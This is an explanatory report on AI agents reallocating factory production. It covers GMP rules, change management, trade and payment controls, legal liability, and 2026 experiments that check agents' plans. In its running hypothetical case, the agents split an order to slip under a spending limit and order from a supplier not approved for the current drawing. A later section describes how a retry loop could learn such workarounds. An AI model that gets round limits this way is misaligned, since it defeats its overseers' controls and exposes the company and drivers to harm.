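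The European Union is revising its guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* covered the chapter on documentation, Annex 11 on computerised systems and a new Annex 22 on AI. The revised Annex 11 would strengthen the controls on audit trails and electronic signatures, but Annex 22 would restrict agents far more. PIC/S, a body through which medicines inspectorates cooperate, published the draft as *Annex 22*. It covers trained models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In these applications, companies should use only models that stay fixed during use and give identical outputs for identical inputs. The draft excludes large language models from such applications.

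A language-model orchestrator therefore could not choose between lines if the choice directly affected quality. It could perhaps rank lines that the company had already validated as equivalent, but a qualified person would have to make sure its outputs were suitable. A contract net agent that applies a programmed rule is outside Annex 22, because it was not trained on data, and would come under Annex 11. The draft of Annex 22 would allow a trained scheduler with frozen parameters even in critical use, after testing. It would also put the model, its system and the whole process under change control and require an evaluation of any change to them. Since a reallocating agent changes the process, it might trigger that evaluation every time it acted.

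The restriction on language models may not survive. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reported that many stakeholders wanted a risk-based approach instead of a categorical prohibition. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) was still considering the matter when it announced its *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* (2026), held on 30 June and 1 July. An August commentary, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), states in its title that the ban may fall and that it does not matter. The *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June EMA meeting give early 2027 as the planned publication date. Annex 22 was still a draft in early November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. Annex 11 had attracted about 2,900 comments, and detailed review of them had not begun in April.

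Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* explains that GMP requirements for makers of veterinary medicines became directly applicable EU law on 16 July 2026, with "shall" replacing "should", and that one annex covers computerised systems and data integrity.

### Process safety

Plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals must follow a form of change control called management of change. The US workplace-safety rule, quoted in DOE's *Management of Change* (2004), and an almost identical environmental rule, in CustomsMobile's *Management of change*, require written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before any change, the company must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters, how long it will last and who must authorize it. The company must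 also inform and train workers whose jobs it affects before start-up. The company chooses the approvers, typically from engineering, operations and safety, and their signatures show who is responsible. A change may take from a few hours to months, depending on its complexity.

"Replacements in kind" are exempt. The workplace-safety rule defines these as replacements that satisfy the design specification, such as a new pump of the same model. *Controlling OSHA's Replacement In Kind* (Weaver and Huang, 2011), a course for engineers, notes that US regulators of workplace safety, nuclear plants and medicines all use this term and "functional equivalence" when discussing repairs. Applying these terms can be difficult. *Replacement in Kind* (2020), a guideline from the insurer AXA XL, lists recognizing that something is a change among the more basic problems in managing change.

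Suppose an agent moves a batch from reactor R1 to reactor R2, which has the same volume and pressure rating. R2 may have a weaker cooling jacket or a relief valve sized for a different reaction, even though the two look interchangeable in an equipment list. If the existing procedures and safety studies cover this batch in R2, the move does not count as a change to the plant. Otherwise it needs a full assessment, which takes far longer than four minutes. The agent can tell the two cases apart only if somebody has put each reactor's safety basis into the data it reads.

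Calling the move temporary would not exempt it. In 1974, a chemical company at Flixborough, England, bypassed a cracked reactor with a temporary pipe to keep producing. The pipe failed about two months later, and the explosion killed 28 people. Rerouting production around a failed unit is one of the main tasks companies have in mind for agents that reallocate production.

### Trade and payments

The trade rules that apply to a product depend on where it comes from and who made it, so a change of supplier can alter its legal status even if the product is physically identical.

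Under EU customs law, a product made in several countries originates where it underwent its last substantial, economically justified processing. Whether machining a foreign casting counts as such processing depends on the product, and trade agreements that grant lower tariffs have their own rules. Customs authorities can issue a binding ruling on origin, which takes up to 120 days, but companies more often rely on a signed declaration from the supplier. One declaration can cover deliveries for up to two years. That suits a stable supply chain, but if agents switch the source of the castings during that period, the declaration may no longer be true.

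The US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act presumes that goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by companies on a government list, involve forced labour, and bars their import unless the importer can rebut the presumption. An EU ban on products of forced labour applies from December 2027. It adds no due-diligence duty of its own, but an importer under investigation will need evidence about its suppliers' suppliers, which can take weeks to gather. The EU deforestation regulation requires a due-diligence statement, including the coordinates of the land where the raw material grew, before certain goods enter the market. It covers natural rubber, so it would not affect a metal housing but could well affect a rubber seal. It applies to larger companies from 30 December 2026, after the EU postponed it for a second time in December 2025.

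Sanctions law works differently, because an internal approval cannot make a prohibited deal lawful. Software can compare a supplier's name with the official lists in seconds, but a compliance officer can take days to clear a possible match, especially if a listed person may own the supplier through other companies. The officer's name normally goes into the file. Agents that choose only from suppliers screened last month can still order from a company that has been added to a list since.

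Payments are subject to financial controls. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting. Auditors look for separation of duties, meaning the person who requests a purchase should not also approve it, confirm delivery and release the payment. Each company sets its own roles and limits. Approval takes minutes to days, and the ERP system stores a user name at each stage.

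Separation of duties works because a second person may notice an error or refuse to take part in a fraud. Two agents built on the same model with similar instructions offer much less protection. One could request an order and the other immediately approve it, and the ERP system would show two user names. But a misleading supplier email that fooled the first agent would probably fool the second. An article on Mondaq recommends approval thresholds and human review for high-risk steps such as approving suppliers and making significant purchases.

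### The brake-housing orders under these rules

The rules on medicines and the deforestation regulation do not apply to the brake housings. Management-of-change rules are unlikely to apply in a machine shop. The table shows how the remaining rules treat each step if a reviewer has only ordinary ERP records.

| Step | Result | Evidence that would settle or change it |
|---|---|---|
| 700 housings to cell B | Undecidable | The customer's approval for cell B and its tools |
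| 500 housings to S2 | Fails part approval | A customer permit issued before the first cut |
| S2 against sanctions lists | Passes if S2's last screening is current | Ownership data for S2 and the maker of the castings |
| Origin of the castings | Undecidable | A supplier's declaration that covers this lot |
| Forced labour in the castings | Undecidable | Records from S2's own suppliers |
| Each €13,000 order against the €20,000 limit | Passes | None needed |
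| Both orders together, €26,000 | Undecidable | The policy on split orders and any blocked attempts |
| Separate request and approval | Undecidable | Who controls the accounts the agents used |

Even though cell B belongs to the same company, the company has to notify the customer if it uses that cell, unless the customer's approval covers it. That approval is usually in the quality department's files. The ERP system may already list cell B as an alternative, but a planner could have made that entry purely to balance capacity.

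The S2 order is a clear failure because S2's approval covers an earlier drawing. The ERP system might still accept it, since supplier records often list a supplier as approved for a part number without giving the drawing revision. If S2 has not started cutting by morning, the company could cancel the orders or ask the customer for a permit. The permit might be easy to get if the revision only corrected a note on the drawing.

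The table's five undecidable entries do not all have the same remedy. Some of the missing evidence, such as the approval for cell B and the record of who controls the accounts, already exists inside the company and only needs to be linked to the order. But the company may never have asked S2 who made the castings.

### How far pre-approved alternatives go

A production manager could fairly object that well-run factories solved the problem of speed long ago by approving alternatives in advance. Under IATF 16949, companies are expected to keep a list of process controls and approved backup methods. US drug law requires notice only of changes "beyond the variations already provided for", according to eCFR. A company can also submit a protocol of tests for a given type of change, and if FDA approves it, later changes of that type may need less reporting. International guidelines on drug development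 describe a "design space", a tested range of materials and process settings. Moving within an approved design space does not count as a change.

On this view, an agent that chooses only among approved options needs no new rule, because it makes the same kind of choice as a planner working from a list, and whoever approved the list is accountable. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), a law firm's summary, similarly argues that existing US and EU manufacturing rules are flexible enough for AI if companies justify and govern it like any other control.

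The objection is right for a large share of cases. If the customer had approved cell B and its tools for the current drawing, moving 700 housings there would have been acceptable however quickly it was done. The ERP or MES would have to refuse any option not on the approved list, because instructing a language model to stay on the list is a much weaker safeguard. Each entry would also need to specify the customer, the drawing revision, an expiry date and perhaps a maximum quantity. With such a list, the agents could not have ordered from S2.

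It is less convincing when several approved changes happen together. Suppose a part goes through five operations, each of which can use the original machine or either of two approved alternatives. The agents can then choose among 3⁵ = 243 routings. If engineers tested each alternative with everything else unchanged, they tested 11 routings, including the original. The other 232 are untested, even though every machine in them is approved. In general, *n* operations with *m* options each give *mⁿ* routings, and testing one change at a time covers 1 + *n*(*m* − 1) of them.

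Most of the untested routings are probably harmless, because a different washing machine seldom affects the position of a drilled hole. But errors can add up. If a bore may be at most 0.05 mm out of position, and an alternative fixture, machine and casting can each shift it by 0.02 mm, any two will keep it within tolerance, but all three can shift it by 0.06 mm. The part is then scrapped or, if the inspection misses the error, fitted to a brake with the defect.

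Medicines regulators have seen this problem. FDA's *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA* advises companies making multiple related changes to follow the strictest reporting category that applies to any of them. This is a sensible precaution, but the category depends only on the most serious single change, so three minor changes still count as minor, although the company must assess their effects. The guidelines on design space go further. They say a company has to understand how settings interact, and they state that a set of individually acceptable ranges is not a design space. A manufacturer of brake housings could apply this idea by approving whole routings instead of single machines.

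Repetition can cause a similar problem. A customer may accept a backup machine for a few nights a year, but an agent might use it every night because it is slightly cheaper. The tools then wear faster than planned, and the exception becomes the normal process without anyone deciding that it should. The two €13,000 orders are a financial example of the same problem. Limits per night and per supplier would catch this, as would counting how often agents use each backup.

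Checking decisions one at a time can also miss a pattern. The article in Pharmaceutical Online describes a tool that classified quality deviations by risk and sent each result to the quality team for approval. Every classification looked reasonable on its own. A periodic review then showed that the tool had rated all the deviations at one packaging site as medium or low, although some should have been high. This happened because the tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and looked for words such as "sterile". This is one consultant's account of one client, but the same problem could easily occur in routing, for example if an agent trained on one plant's scrap records kept sending difficult parts to another.

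Approving the options also leaves the agent that picks among them unassessed. Companies should treat introducing the agent, or later changing its model or ranking rule, as a process change. Annex 22 would require this for critical uses in medicines. In the car industry, TÜV NORD CERT's *Description of the Certification Procedure IATF 16949:2016* obliges certified companies to report imminent changes that may affect the capability of their quality management system. Letting agents reallocate production at night could well be such a change.

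Pre-approval is weakest in trade, where the relevant facts change outside the company's control. A supplier can change its sourcing or appear on a sanctions list between orders, so an agent needs a fresh check even for a supplier that passed before. For part approvals, the main obstacle is cost. Every alternative needs its own trial run and the customer's consent, yet most will rarely be used, so companies have an incentive to approve machines one by one and let the agents combine them.

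## Who answers in law for what an agent orders or changes

Nobody at the brake-housing company read the two S2 orders before they went out, and the work breached the customer's part-approval rule, but the company is almost certainly still bound by the orders. Contract law treats an agent as a tool of whoever uses it, and product liability law can make manufacturers pay for defective products even if nobody was at fault. Under both, the responsible party is usually a company. Neither identifies the employee who should answer for choosing S2, and both are a poor guide to who deserves blame.

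### Orders that nobody read

US law settled long before language models that a machine can bind its user to a contract. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that initiates or responds to transactions without a person's review. The drafters' notes explain that such an agent binds its user whether or not anyone reviewed the transaction. In one of their examples, which is close to the brake-housing case, a carmaker's computer sends an order when the data it receives fall within programmed limits, and the supplier's computer confirms the order and processes the shipment. Under the Massachusetts General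 Court's *Section 14*, that state's version of the rule, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or saw the terms.

The drafters reasoned that a tool has no will, so the person who uses it is responsible for the results. They also foresaw that programs might learn from experience and write their own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. But the Act mainly gives electronic records the same legal standing as paper. It leaves the law of mistake, for example, largely as it was, so a dispute over an agent that behaved strangely would be decided mostly under ordinary contract law.

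The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations commission on trade law adopted in July 2024, deals with strange behaviour more directly. An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent an automated action from being attributed to someone. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated action. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The accompanying guide lists factors that help to identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited. All of these point to the brake-housing company, even if a vendor hosted the agents.

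Article 8, an optional provision, makes an exception to this rule. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. An order for 50,000 housings instead of 500 might qualify if S2 could see that its customer had never bought on that scale. The two S2 orders probably would not qualify, because splitting an order is a foreseeable response to a limit per order and S2 had no reason to think that anyone would object. The night planner's limit probably would not help either, because a company usually cannot rely on an internal limit that the other side had no reason to know about.

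Under Article 10 of the Model Law, a party cannot excuse a breach of the law solely on the ground that it used an automated system. The guide extends this rule to breaches of contract, so if the brake-housing company had promised its customer parts from an approved source, it could not defend itself by explaining that an agent chose S2.

### When a cracked housing injures a driver

An injured driver has no contract with the brake-housing company, so would rely on other law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products that come onto the market or into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, which left products first sold on that day under neither the old directive nor the new one, and a correction in May 2026 fixed this.) The 1985 directive still covers earlier products, so for some years the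 rules for a particular housing will depend on when it was first sold.

Member States have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. A directive does not normally give a person rights against a private company until a state has done this. In a country that is late, the driver would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. National laws may still differ on whether a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

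Under the Directive, only natural persons can claim compensation. It covers death and injury, damage to property unless its owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. The driver could therefore claim for a broken arm and a neighbour for a damaged garage, but the carmaker could not claim the cost of a recall. The driver and the neighbour could claim against the carmaker, S2 or the brake-housing company, which counts as a manufacturer of the S2 housings because it had them made. If several of them are liable, the driver can recover the whole amount from any one of them. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to the driver by showing that a third party's act contributed to the accident.

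Software now counts as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, as does a company that develops agents for its own use. The driver could in principle claim against the vendor of the agents, but would have to show that the software itself lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect. This may be difficult to show for a scheduler, because a purchase order, a drawing and a machined part lie between it and the accident. It would be easier to show for an agent that injured an operator by changing a robot's speed. In that case, the vendor could not defend itself by arguing that the agent learned the behaviour after sale, provided the learning was within the vendor's control.

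### How missing logs affect the case

The driver must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but does not have to explain how the agents chose S2. A cracked housing may be enough to prove the defect. The decision record can still affect the outcome at several points.

Under Article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence at the defendant's disposal, within limits that protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, this may include documents the defendant has to compile for the purpose. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. A company that had deleted its logs on a normal schedule could argue that it withheld nothing, since the logs were no longer at its disposal. The Directive does not settle this point. Either way, the company would have lost evidence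 it might need to rebut other presumptions, such as the one that applies when a claimant faces excessive technical difficulty and shows that a defect is likely.

A court also presumes a defect if a product lacks logging equipment that safety law requires. This presumption could apply to machines that lack the logs described earlier, but not to agents that only move orders, because safety law doesn't require them to keep such logs.

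Poor records can also increase the number of products treated as defective. A court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Suppose the cracked housing came from S2. If the company can show which 500 housings S2 made and to which drawing, only those are suspect. If no record links the order to the parts, all 1,200 may be suspect, and the company may have to recall 700 sound ones.

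The companies will also argue among themselves about who should bear the cost. A component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect resulted from instructions from the maker of the product that contains the component. If an agent had sent S2 the outdated drawing, S2 might rely on this defence, or raise the same point when the brake-housing company tried to recover its money. If the agent had sent the current drawing and S2 had used an old one from its files, S2 would be at fault. Without the messages, neither company could easily prove which drawing the agent sent.

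People can sue long after the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs has passed. They have three years from when they learn of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product came onto the market, or after 25 years for some injuries that appear slowly.

### Why the vendor may not pay

If the agents caused the loss, the company will want to recover it from their vendor. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Foley & Lardner warns that standard AI contracts typically cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid, often a year's subscription, and exclude consequential damages such as downtime, lost production and expedited freight. If the company pays €60,000 a year for its agents and a recall costs €900,000, the cap alone would limit recovery to under 7% of the loss, and the exclusion might prevent any recovery.

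Many losses from reallocation injure nobody, so the Directive does not cover them. In one of Foley & Lardner's examples, an agent mistakes a delay in the data for a delay in the shipment and orders air freight, but the original goods arrive on time. The manufacturer can then rely only on its contract with the vendor. It would have to show whether the model, the data, the configuration or its own lack of oversight caused the mistake, and a different company may be responsible in each case. The firm therefore recommends that contracts set higher liability caps and guarantee access to decision logs and the vendor's cooperation with audits.

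This is the opinion of a firm that advises manufacturers, and it includes no figures on how common such terms are. Large buyers can probably negotiate better ones, and some legal systems, including Germany's, review standard terms even between businesses. Still, a vendor that serves hundreds of factories has a strong reason to resist unlimited liability for purchases it never sees. The Directive allows a manufacturer that uses a small company's software in its product to agree not to recover compensation from that company, but the agreement cannot reduce what the injured person receives.

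### Liability, accountability and blame

Responsibility can mean liability, accountability or blame. A liable company has to pay or perform. An accountable employee has to explain the decision and correct whatever allowed it. Blame depends on what a person knew, could control and ought to have done. People can be accountable without being to blame, for example when a plant manager answers for a colleague's honest mistake.

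Suppose the night planner was on shift but did not look at the screen between 02:10 and 02:14, and the ERP system recorded both S2 orders under the planner's authority. The company is bound by the orders and may be liable for the housings, but it is doubtful that the planner is the accountable person. Someone else may have connected the agents to the planner's authority limit. If the planner never agreed to this, whoever made or approved the connection granted the agents their authority, even though the ERP record shows the planner's name.

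The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame for some of the harm they cause. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot fully predict or control what it will do, and the machine itself cannot deserve blame.

The argument works well for the planner, who neither chose the rule for ranking bids nor knew it was in use that night, but it is weaker for the company as a whole. Human buyers also split orders to stay below a limit, so the manager who set the limit per order could have foreseen that the agents might do the same. An engineer who left the drawing revision out of the conditions for bidders made an ordinary mistake. There would be a real gap only if the agents had done something that a careful manager or engineer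 could not have anticipated, and without a record of the agents' attempts, nobody could tell whether they had.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to prevent such gaps in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their "tracing" condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A planner who had been trained on the agents and knowingly accepted the role could meet this condition even without seeing the S2 orders, but a planner named only by default in a settings file could not. The company would then have to find someone else who did, perhaps the manager who approved the agents.

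Tracing in this sense differs from decision traceability. A log can accurately record that the agents used the planner's authority even if the planner understood nothing about them.

Such a log could even make matters worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish examined accidents including Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, and found that blame tended to fall on the nearest human operators, who had only limited control over the automated systems. She called this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Fink uses the related term "liability sponge" for a human overseer who absorbs liability that would otherwise reach the people who built or deployed the system. An overseer assigned under Article 14 of the AI Act could end up in the same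 position.

The night planner fits both descriptions well. The ERP system shows only one human name beside the S2 orders, the planner's, and doesn't show the engineer's ranking rule or the manager's limit. Many European legal systems restrict what employers can recover from employees for ordinary carelessness, so the planner may not have to pay, but could easily lose the job. A decision record that also names the people who set the limit, wrote the rule and connected the agents would make dismissal less likely.

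### What organisational liability leaves open

Lawyers answer the responsibility gap by arguing that the company should bear the risk, because it chose to use the agents and profits from them. The law can impose this without finding a guilty employee, and it gives the company a financial reason to improve its agents. UNCITRAL starts from the same principle for contracts, and the Directive applies liability without fault to products. For compensation, this argument is largely convincing, because the injured driver can be paid without anyone deciding whether the planner deserved blame.

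It is less complete when several companies are involved. The law firm Steptoe observes that responsibility may be difficult to allocate among model developers, system providers, and the companies and people who use them. Under joint liability, the driver does not have to work out each company's share, but the companies do, and they need each other's logs to do it. The Directive permits but does not require national compensation schemes for cases where every liable company is insolvent.

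Organisational liability also does not identify what the company should change. The company could pay the driver, dismiss the planner and keep the limit per order, and the next night's agents could split an order in the same way. Finally, liability generally requires a loss. If the S2 housings had been sound, no driver would have sued, and the company might never have asked who had let its agents order from a supplier with an outdated approval.

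## Experiments with agents in test factories and simulated supply chains

A claim or complaint about the S2 housings can only come after S2 has made them, so it would be cheaper for software to stop a bad plan at 02:14, before anyone cuts metal. In 2026, researchers tested several ways of doing this with language-model agents in laboratory set-ups and simulations. Their checks caught many bad plans, but each check covered only what somebody had written into it. None of the experiments measured whether a human supervisor would have caught the rest.

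### Checking a plan against written rules

Formal logic can rule out a plan before any robot moves. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2026) tests this on an assembly task for several robots. A product agent, responsible for one product, uses GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, to turn a request in ordinary language into a plan that assigns subtasks to robots. A resource agent describes each robot as a finite-state automaton, which is a set of states, such as "idle" or "pick", and the events that move the robot between them. A central controller agent then checks the combined plan.

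1. A person who knows the safety rules writes them in ordinary language. A language model helps to translate each rule into temporal logic, a notation for the order in which events may happen, and an expert confirms the translation.
2. Software turns each formula into a small automaton with a violation state.
3. Software also turns the product agent's plan into an automaton, which covers the different orders in which the robots could carry out the subtasks.
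4. The controller searches the combinations of plan states and rule states that the robots could reach. If it finds a violation, it sends the product agent the broken rule and the events that led to it.
5. The product agent revises the plan, at most five times.

The tests used ordering rules and exclusion rules. The ordering rule ¬*b* U *a* means that *b* may not happen until *a* has happened. The exclusion rule G ¬(*c* ∧ *d*) means that *c* and *d* may never happen at the same time. In one example, the plan let a robot start moving a gear before the pin, although the pin had to come first.

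The ordering rule would also fit the brake housings. If *b* is the first cut at S2 and *a* is the customer's approval of S2 for the current drawing, the formula ¬*b* U *a* would have stopped the S2 plan. But under the standard definition, the formula also requires *a* to happen at some point, so the controller would reject a plan that leaves S2 out and therefore never needs the approval. To avoid this, an engineer would have to use a weaker form of "until". The expert in step 1 is meant to catch such mistakes, and the whole check depends on that person's attention.

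Lim and colleagues ran each of three scenarios 20 times. For comparison, they had GPT-5 write plans with the rules in ordinary language but without the checker.

| Robots / parts / rules | Rules satisfied without checker | Rules satisfied with checker | Mean repair attempts | Mean checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 3 / 2 | 50% | 92.5% | 1.8 | 0.10 s |
| 3 / 4 / 3 | 75.93% | 91.67% | 2.2 | 1.53 s |
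| 4 / 6 / 4 | 50% | 86.25% | 3.9 | 25.46 s |

The improvement is large, but the percentages count rules and not plans. In the largest scenario, 20 plans with four rules each make 80 checks, and 86.25% of these is 69, which leaves 11 broken rules. They could all sit in three plans or be spread over 11, so between 15% and 55% of the final plans were still unsafe in some respect. (The 75.93% in the second scenario cannot come from 60 checks. It equals 41 out of 54, which would fit 18 trials.)

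The controller can detect these remaining violations, so a factory could refuse the plans and call a person. Lim and colleagues do not describe who takes over after the fifth attempt. This handover would matter a great deal in a live plant, because it would involve the plans that the agent could not repair.

Checking time is the other constraint. The controller explored 170 states in the smallest scenario, 1,378 in the next and 14,618 in the largest, because more robots can act in parallel in more ways. A 25-second check would fit easily into a four-minute reallocation, but if checking time kept growing at the same rate, another increase of this size would bring it to about seven minutes. Lim and colleagues propose dividing the check among parts of the plant and using more efficient search methods.

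The controller's messages to the agent would be useful to a reviewer. Each contains the unsafe plan, the broken rule and the sequence of events, and the agent must give a reason for every repair. Lim and colleagues use this material as feedback and do not present it as a log. If the brake-housing company had stored similar records, it could tell whether an agent first tried to place a single order of €26,000 and then split it.

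The same loop could also produce such a split. An agent that learns which rule blocked its plan and can retry until the plan passes will look for any change that satisfies the rule. If the rule is "no order above €20,000", two orders of €13,000 are a valid repair. Lim and colleagues report no such case, and their rules about robots leave less room for it than a spending limit does. But a company that applied the method to purchasing would have to apply the limit to the night's total, and would do well to have a person review any plan that passed only after a repair.

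### Removing commands the agent should not use

Another safeguard works one command at a time. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) simulated a small factory modelled on a real demonstration line. The factory makes plates with up to five wooden blocks. A six-sided conveyor connects a plate dispenser, two assembly modules, an inspection station, a recycling module that removes blocks, and a delivery point. Each machine offers "skills", such as inserting a block, through OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial equipment. The agents exchange messages over MQTT, a protocol in which senders publish to named topics and receivers subscribe to them.

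Before each call to the language model, software removes physically impossible commands from the agent's list. For example, an agent cannot order an inspection until the plate is inside the inspection module. The limit therefore does not depend on the agent following its instructions.

However, the filter checks only what is physically possible, so the second assembly module stays on the list even if a customer has not approved it for the part. A manufacturer could add this condition fairly easily if the filter could read its part approvals, but many companies would first have to put them in a database.

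Köhle and colleagues compared three arrangements: an orchestrator that delegates to an agent for each module, agents that pass work directly to one another (peer-to-peer), and a single agent that controls everything. All used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, on one workstation. Each arrangement attempted nine production challenges ten times, for 270 runs in total. The first five challenges were ordinary orders, including one with an empty magazine and one with a defective block, and the other four were harder. Every arrangement solved the first five every time.

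| Challenge | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two orders at once | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| First assembly module holds only defective blocks | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| First assembly module reports success but places no blocks | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| A conveyor segment reports success but does not move the plate | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Mean of all nine challenges | 87% | 93% | 93% |

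The averages look reassuring partly because five of the nine challenges were easy. On the last three alone, the orchestrator solved 63% of runs, while each of the other arrangements solved 80%.

Two of these challenges are silent faults, in which a machine reports success although nothing has happened. A conventional control program can handle such a fault only if a programmer foresaw it. The agents had no instructions for it but still often diagnosed it. The orchestrator did best on the conveyor fault, probably because it dealt only with transport and had information about the whole belt. In the peer-to-peer arrangement, information about the blocked segment had to pass through several agents. With ten runs each, the difference between 40% and 50% could easily be due to chance, but the gap between either and 100% probably is not.

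The orchestrator performed badly when the first assembly module contained only defective blocks. In the failed runs, it sent plates back and forth between assembly and inspection without trying the other module. Such a run used about two million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and timed out after more than 17 minutes. Even the two successful runs took 258 and 292 commands, compared with 18 for a controller given advance information about the defect. Köhle and colleagues put the computing cost of the worst case at about $0.26. On a real line, repeatedly building, inspecting and dismantling plates would cost much more in machine time and parts. A limit on repeated attempts, followed by a call to an operator, would be a simple precaution.

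Köhle and colleagues count a run as solved if the agents fulfil the order, so moving assembly to the second module counts as a success. A maker of car parts would need the customer's permission for the same move unless the part approval already covered that module. Agents that are better at working around a fault could therefore break the part-approval rule more often, and the solve rate would not reflect this.

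In the same experiment, software gave the agent a summary of the factory's current state before each decision. Without this summary, the single agent's success rate on the conveyor fault fell from 40% to 20%. The summary came from events that the simulator published after each change of state, so it presumably showed that the plate had not moved. A real plant would need a sensor at that point on the belt to detect this. If the software relied on the conveyor's own report instead, the summary would give the wrong position for the plate, and so would any log based on the same messages.

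People had only a small role. When a magazine was empty, the agent requested a refill and waited for an operator to confirm it. Nobody approved route changes. Köhle and colleagues recorded commands, tokens and some of the agents' written reasoning, including a passage from the single agent on whether the first module was producing defective blocks. These records would help a reviewer, but the team did not test whether someone outside the project could reconstruct a run from them.

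### Trying the plan in a digital twin first

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a plant on which a company can test changes. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (Ko and Lin, 2026) places one between the language model and the operator, in a workflow with three stages: propose, verify and decide. The plant is virtual and has four lines, each with a robot arm that sorts surgical instruments.

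An operator might ask for line 1 to sort at least 90 instruments an hour. The language model turns the request into a structured requirement, and the system generates three plans. The digital twin simulates each plan that passes a first check. Software then rejects any plan that breaks a mandatory constraint, such as the required throughput, and ranks the rest. The operator sees the top-ranked plan with the evidence and can accept, revise or cancel it. If every plan fails, the system gives the reasons and prompts the operator to revise the request. Of the three factory prototypes, only this one requires approval before a change of plan.

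Ko and Lin tested the workflow on 28 cases, and 18 (64%) ended correctly, counting correct refusals. Only three of ten requests for a change went through all the steps without manual correction. The system intercepted seven of eight deliberately invalid requests, such as one with a negative throughput target, but it accepted a target for "line −2", which does not exist. It also rejected all the candidates in two cases where none met the throughput constraints. In two more cases, the simulation produced incomplete evidence, and the system rightly withheld a recommendation.

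In the most instructive case, an operator asked for a line to give priority to instruments other than scissors, but the language model mistranslated this as "first come, first served". The digital twin then simulated the wrong rule and reported no deviation from it. The system later rejected the plan, but only because its throughput was too low. If the throughput had been high enough, the operator might have received a recommendation to use the plan, along with a report showing no deviations.

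A digital twin can test whether a plan meets its specification, but not whether the specification matches what the operator wanted. In Ko and Lin's tests, all 12 outputs checked for format passed, but 13 of the 27 cases checked for meaning failed. They also gave one request to three language models, three times each. All nine answers had a valid format, but only two were correct. One model applied a target for line 1 to all four lines every time. The same problem would arise with the brake housings if an agent put the wrong drawing revision into the specification, because the simulation would show the outdated part being machined without faults.

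The system keeps something close to a decision record, linking the original request to the requirement, the candidates, the simulation results and the operator's decision. Because Ko and Lin had kept the request next to the specification, they could find the mistranslation afterwards. In another case they reconstructed how long each stage had taken. Their automated scoring was less dependable. Of the 18 cases that their test script marked as passed, four were failures on review, and the script also marked three correct responses as failed. A company should therefore be cautious about a log that contains only "check passed".

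The workflow took about ten minutes on average from the request to the final record, including nearly three minutes of simulation. The brake-housing reallocation took four minutes, but the company had almost 16 hours left before delivery and could have waited longer. Ten minutes would be too slow for a part that must leave within a quarter of an hour.

The prototype provides little evidence about human approval. Ko and Lin, who built the system, also acted as its operators, confirmed the requirements and judged the results. All four records that reached a final human review passed it, but two came from the same simulation run. A night planner who had other duties and did not help design the system might review the records less well.

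### How common such checks are

The three prototypes may give too favourable a picture, since both Lim and colleagues and Ko and Lin wrote their papers to present a safeguard. Henkel and colleagues reviewed 88 industrial agent systems but did not count how many had checks before execution. The closest figures they give are that 29 systems (33.0%) had some simulation capability and 58 (65.9%) interacted with people. Both probably overstate how common safeguards are, because a system can use simulation for purposes other than testing its next action, and a chat window counts as interaction even if nobody has to approve anything.

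Many of the 88 systems may not have needed such checks. 71 were meant partly or wholly to assist a user, so in many cases a person presumably read the advice and then acted. The need grows when agents carry out their own plans. Only 19 systems dealt with production and seven with logistics and supply chains, and only eight came with evidence oriented towards real deployment. The literature search predates the three prototypes by about a year. Nobody seems to know how many factory agents now in use have their plans checked by independent software.

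### The beer distribution game

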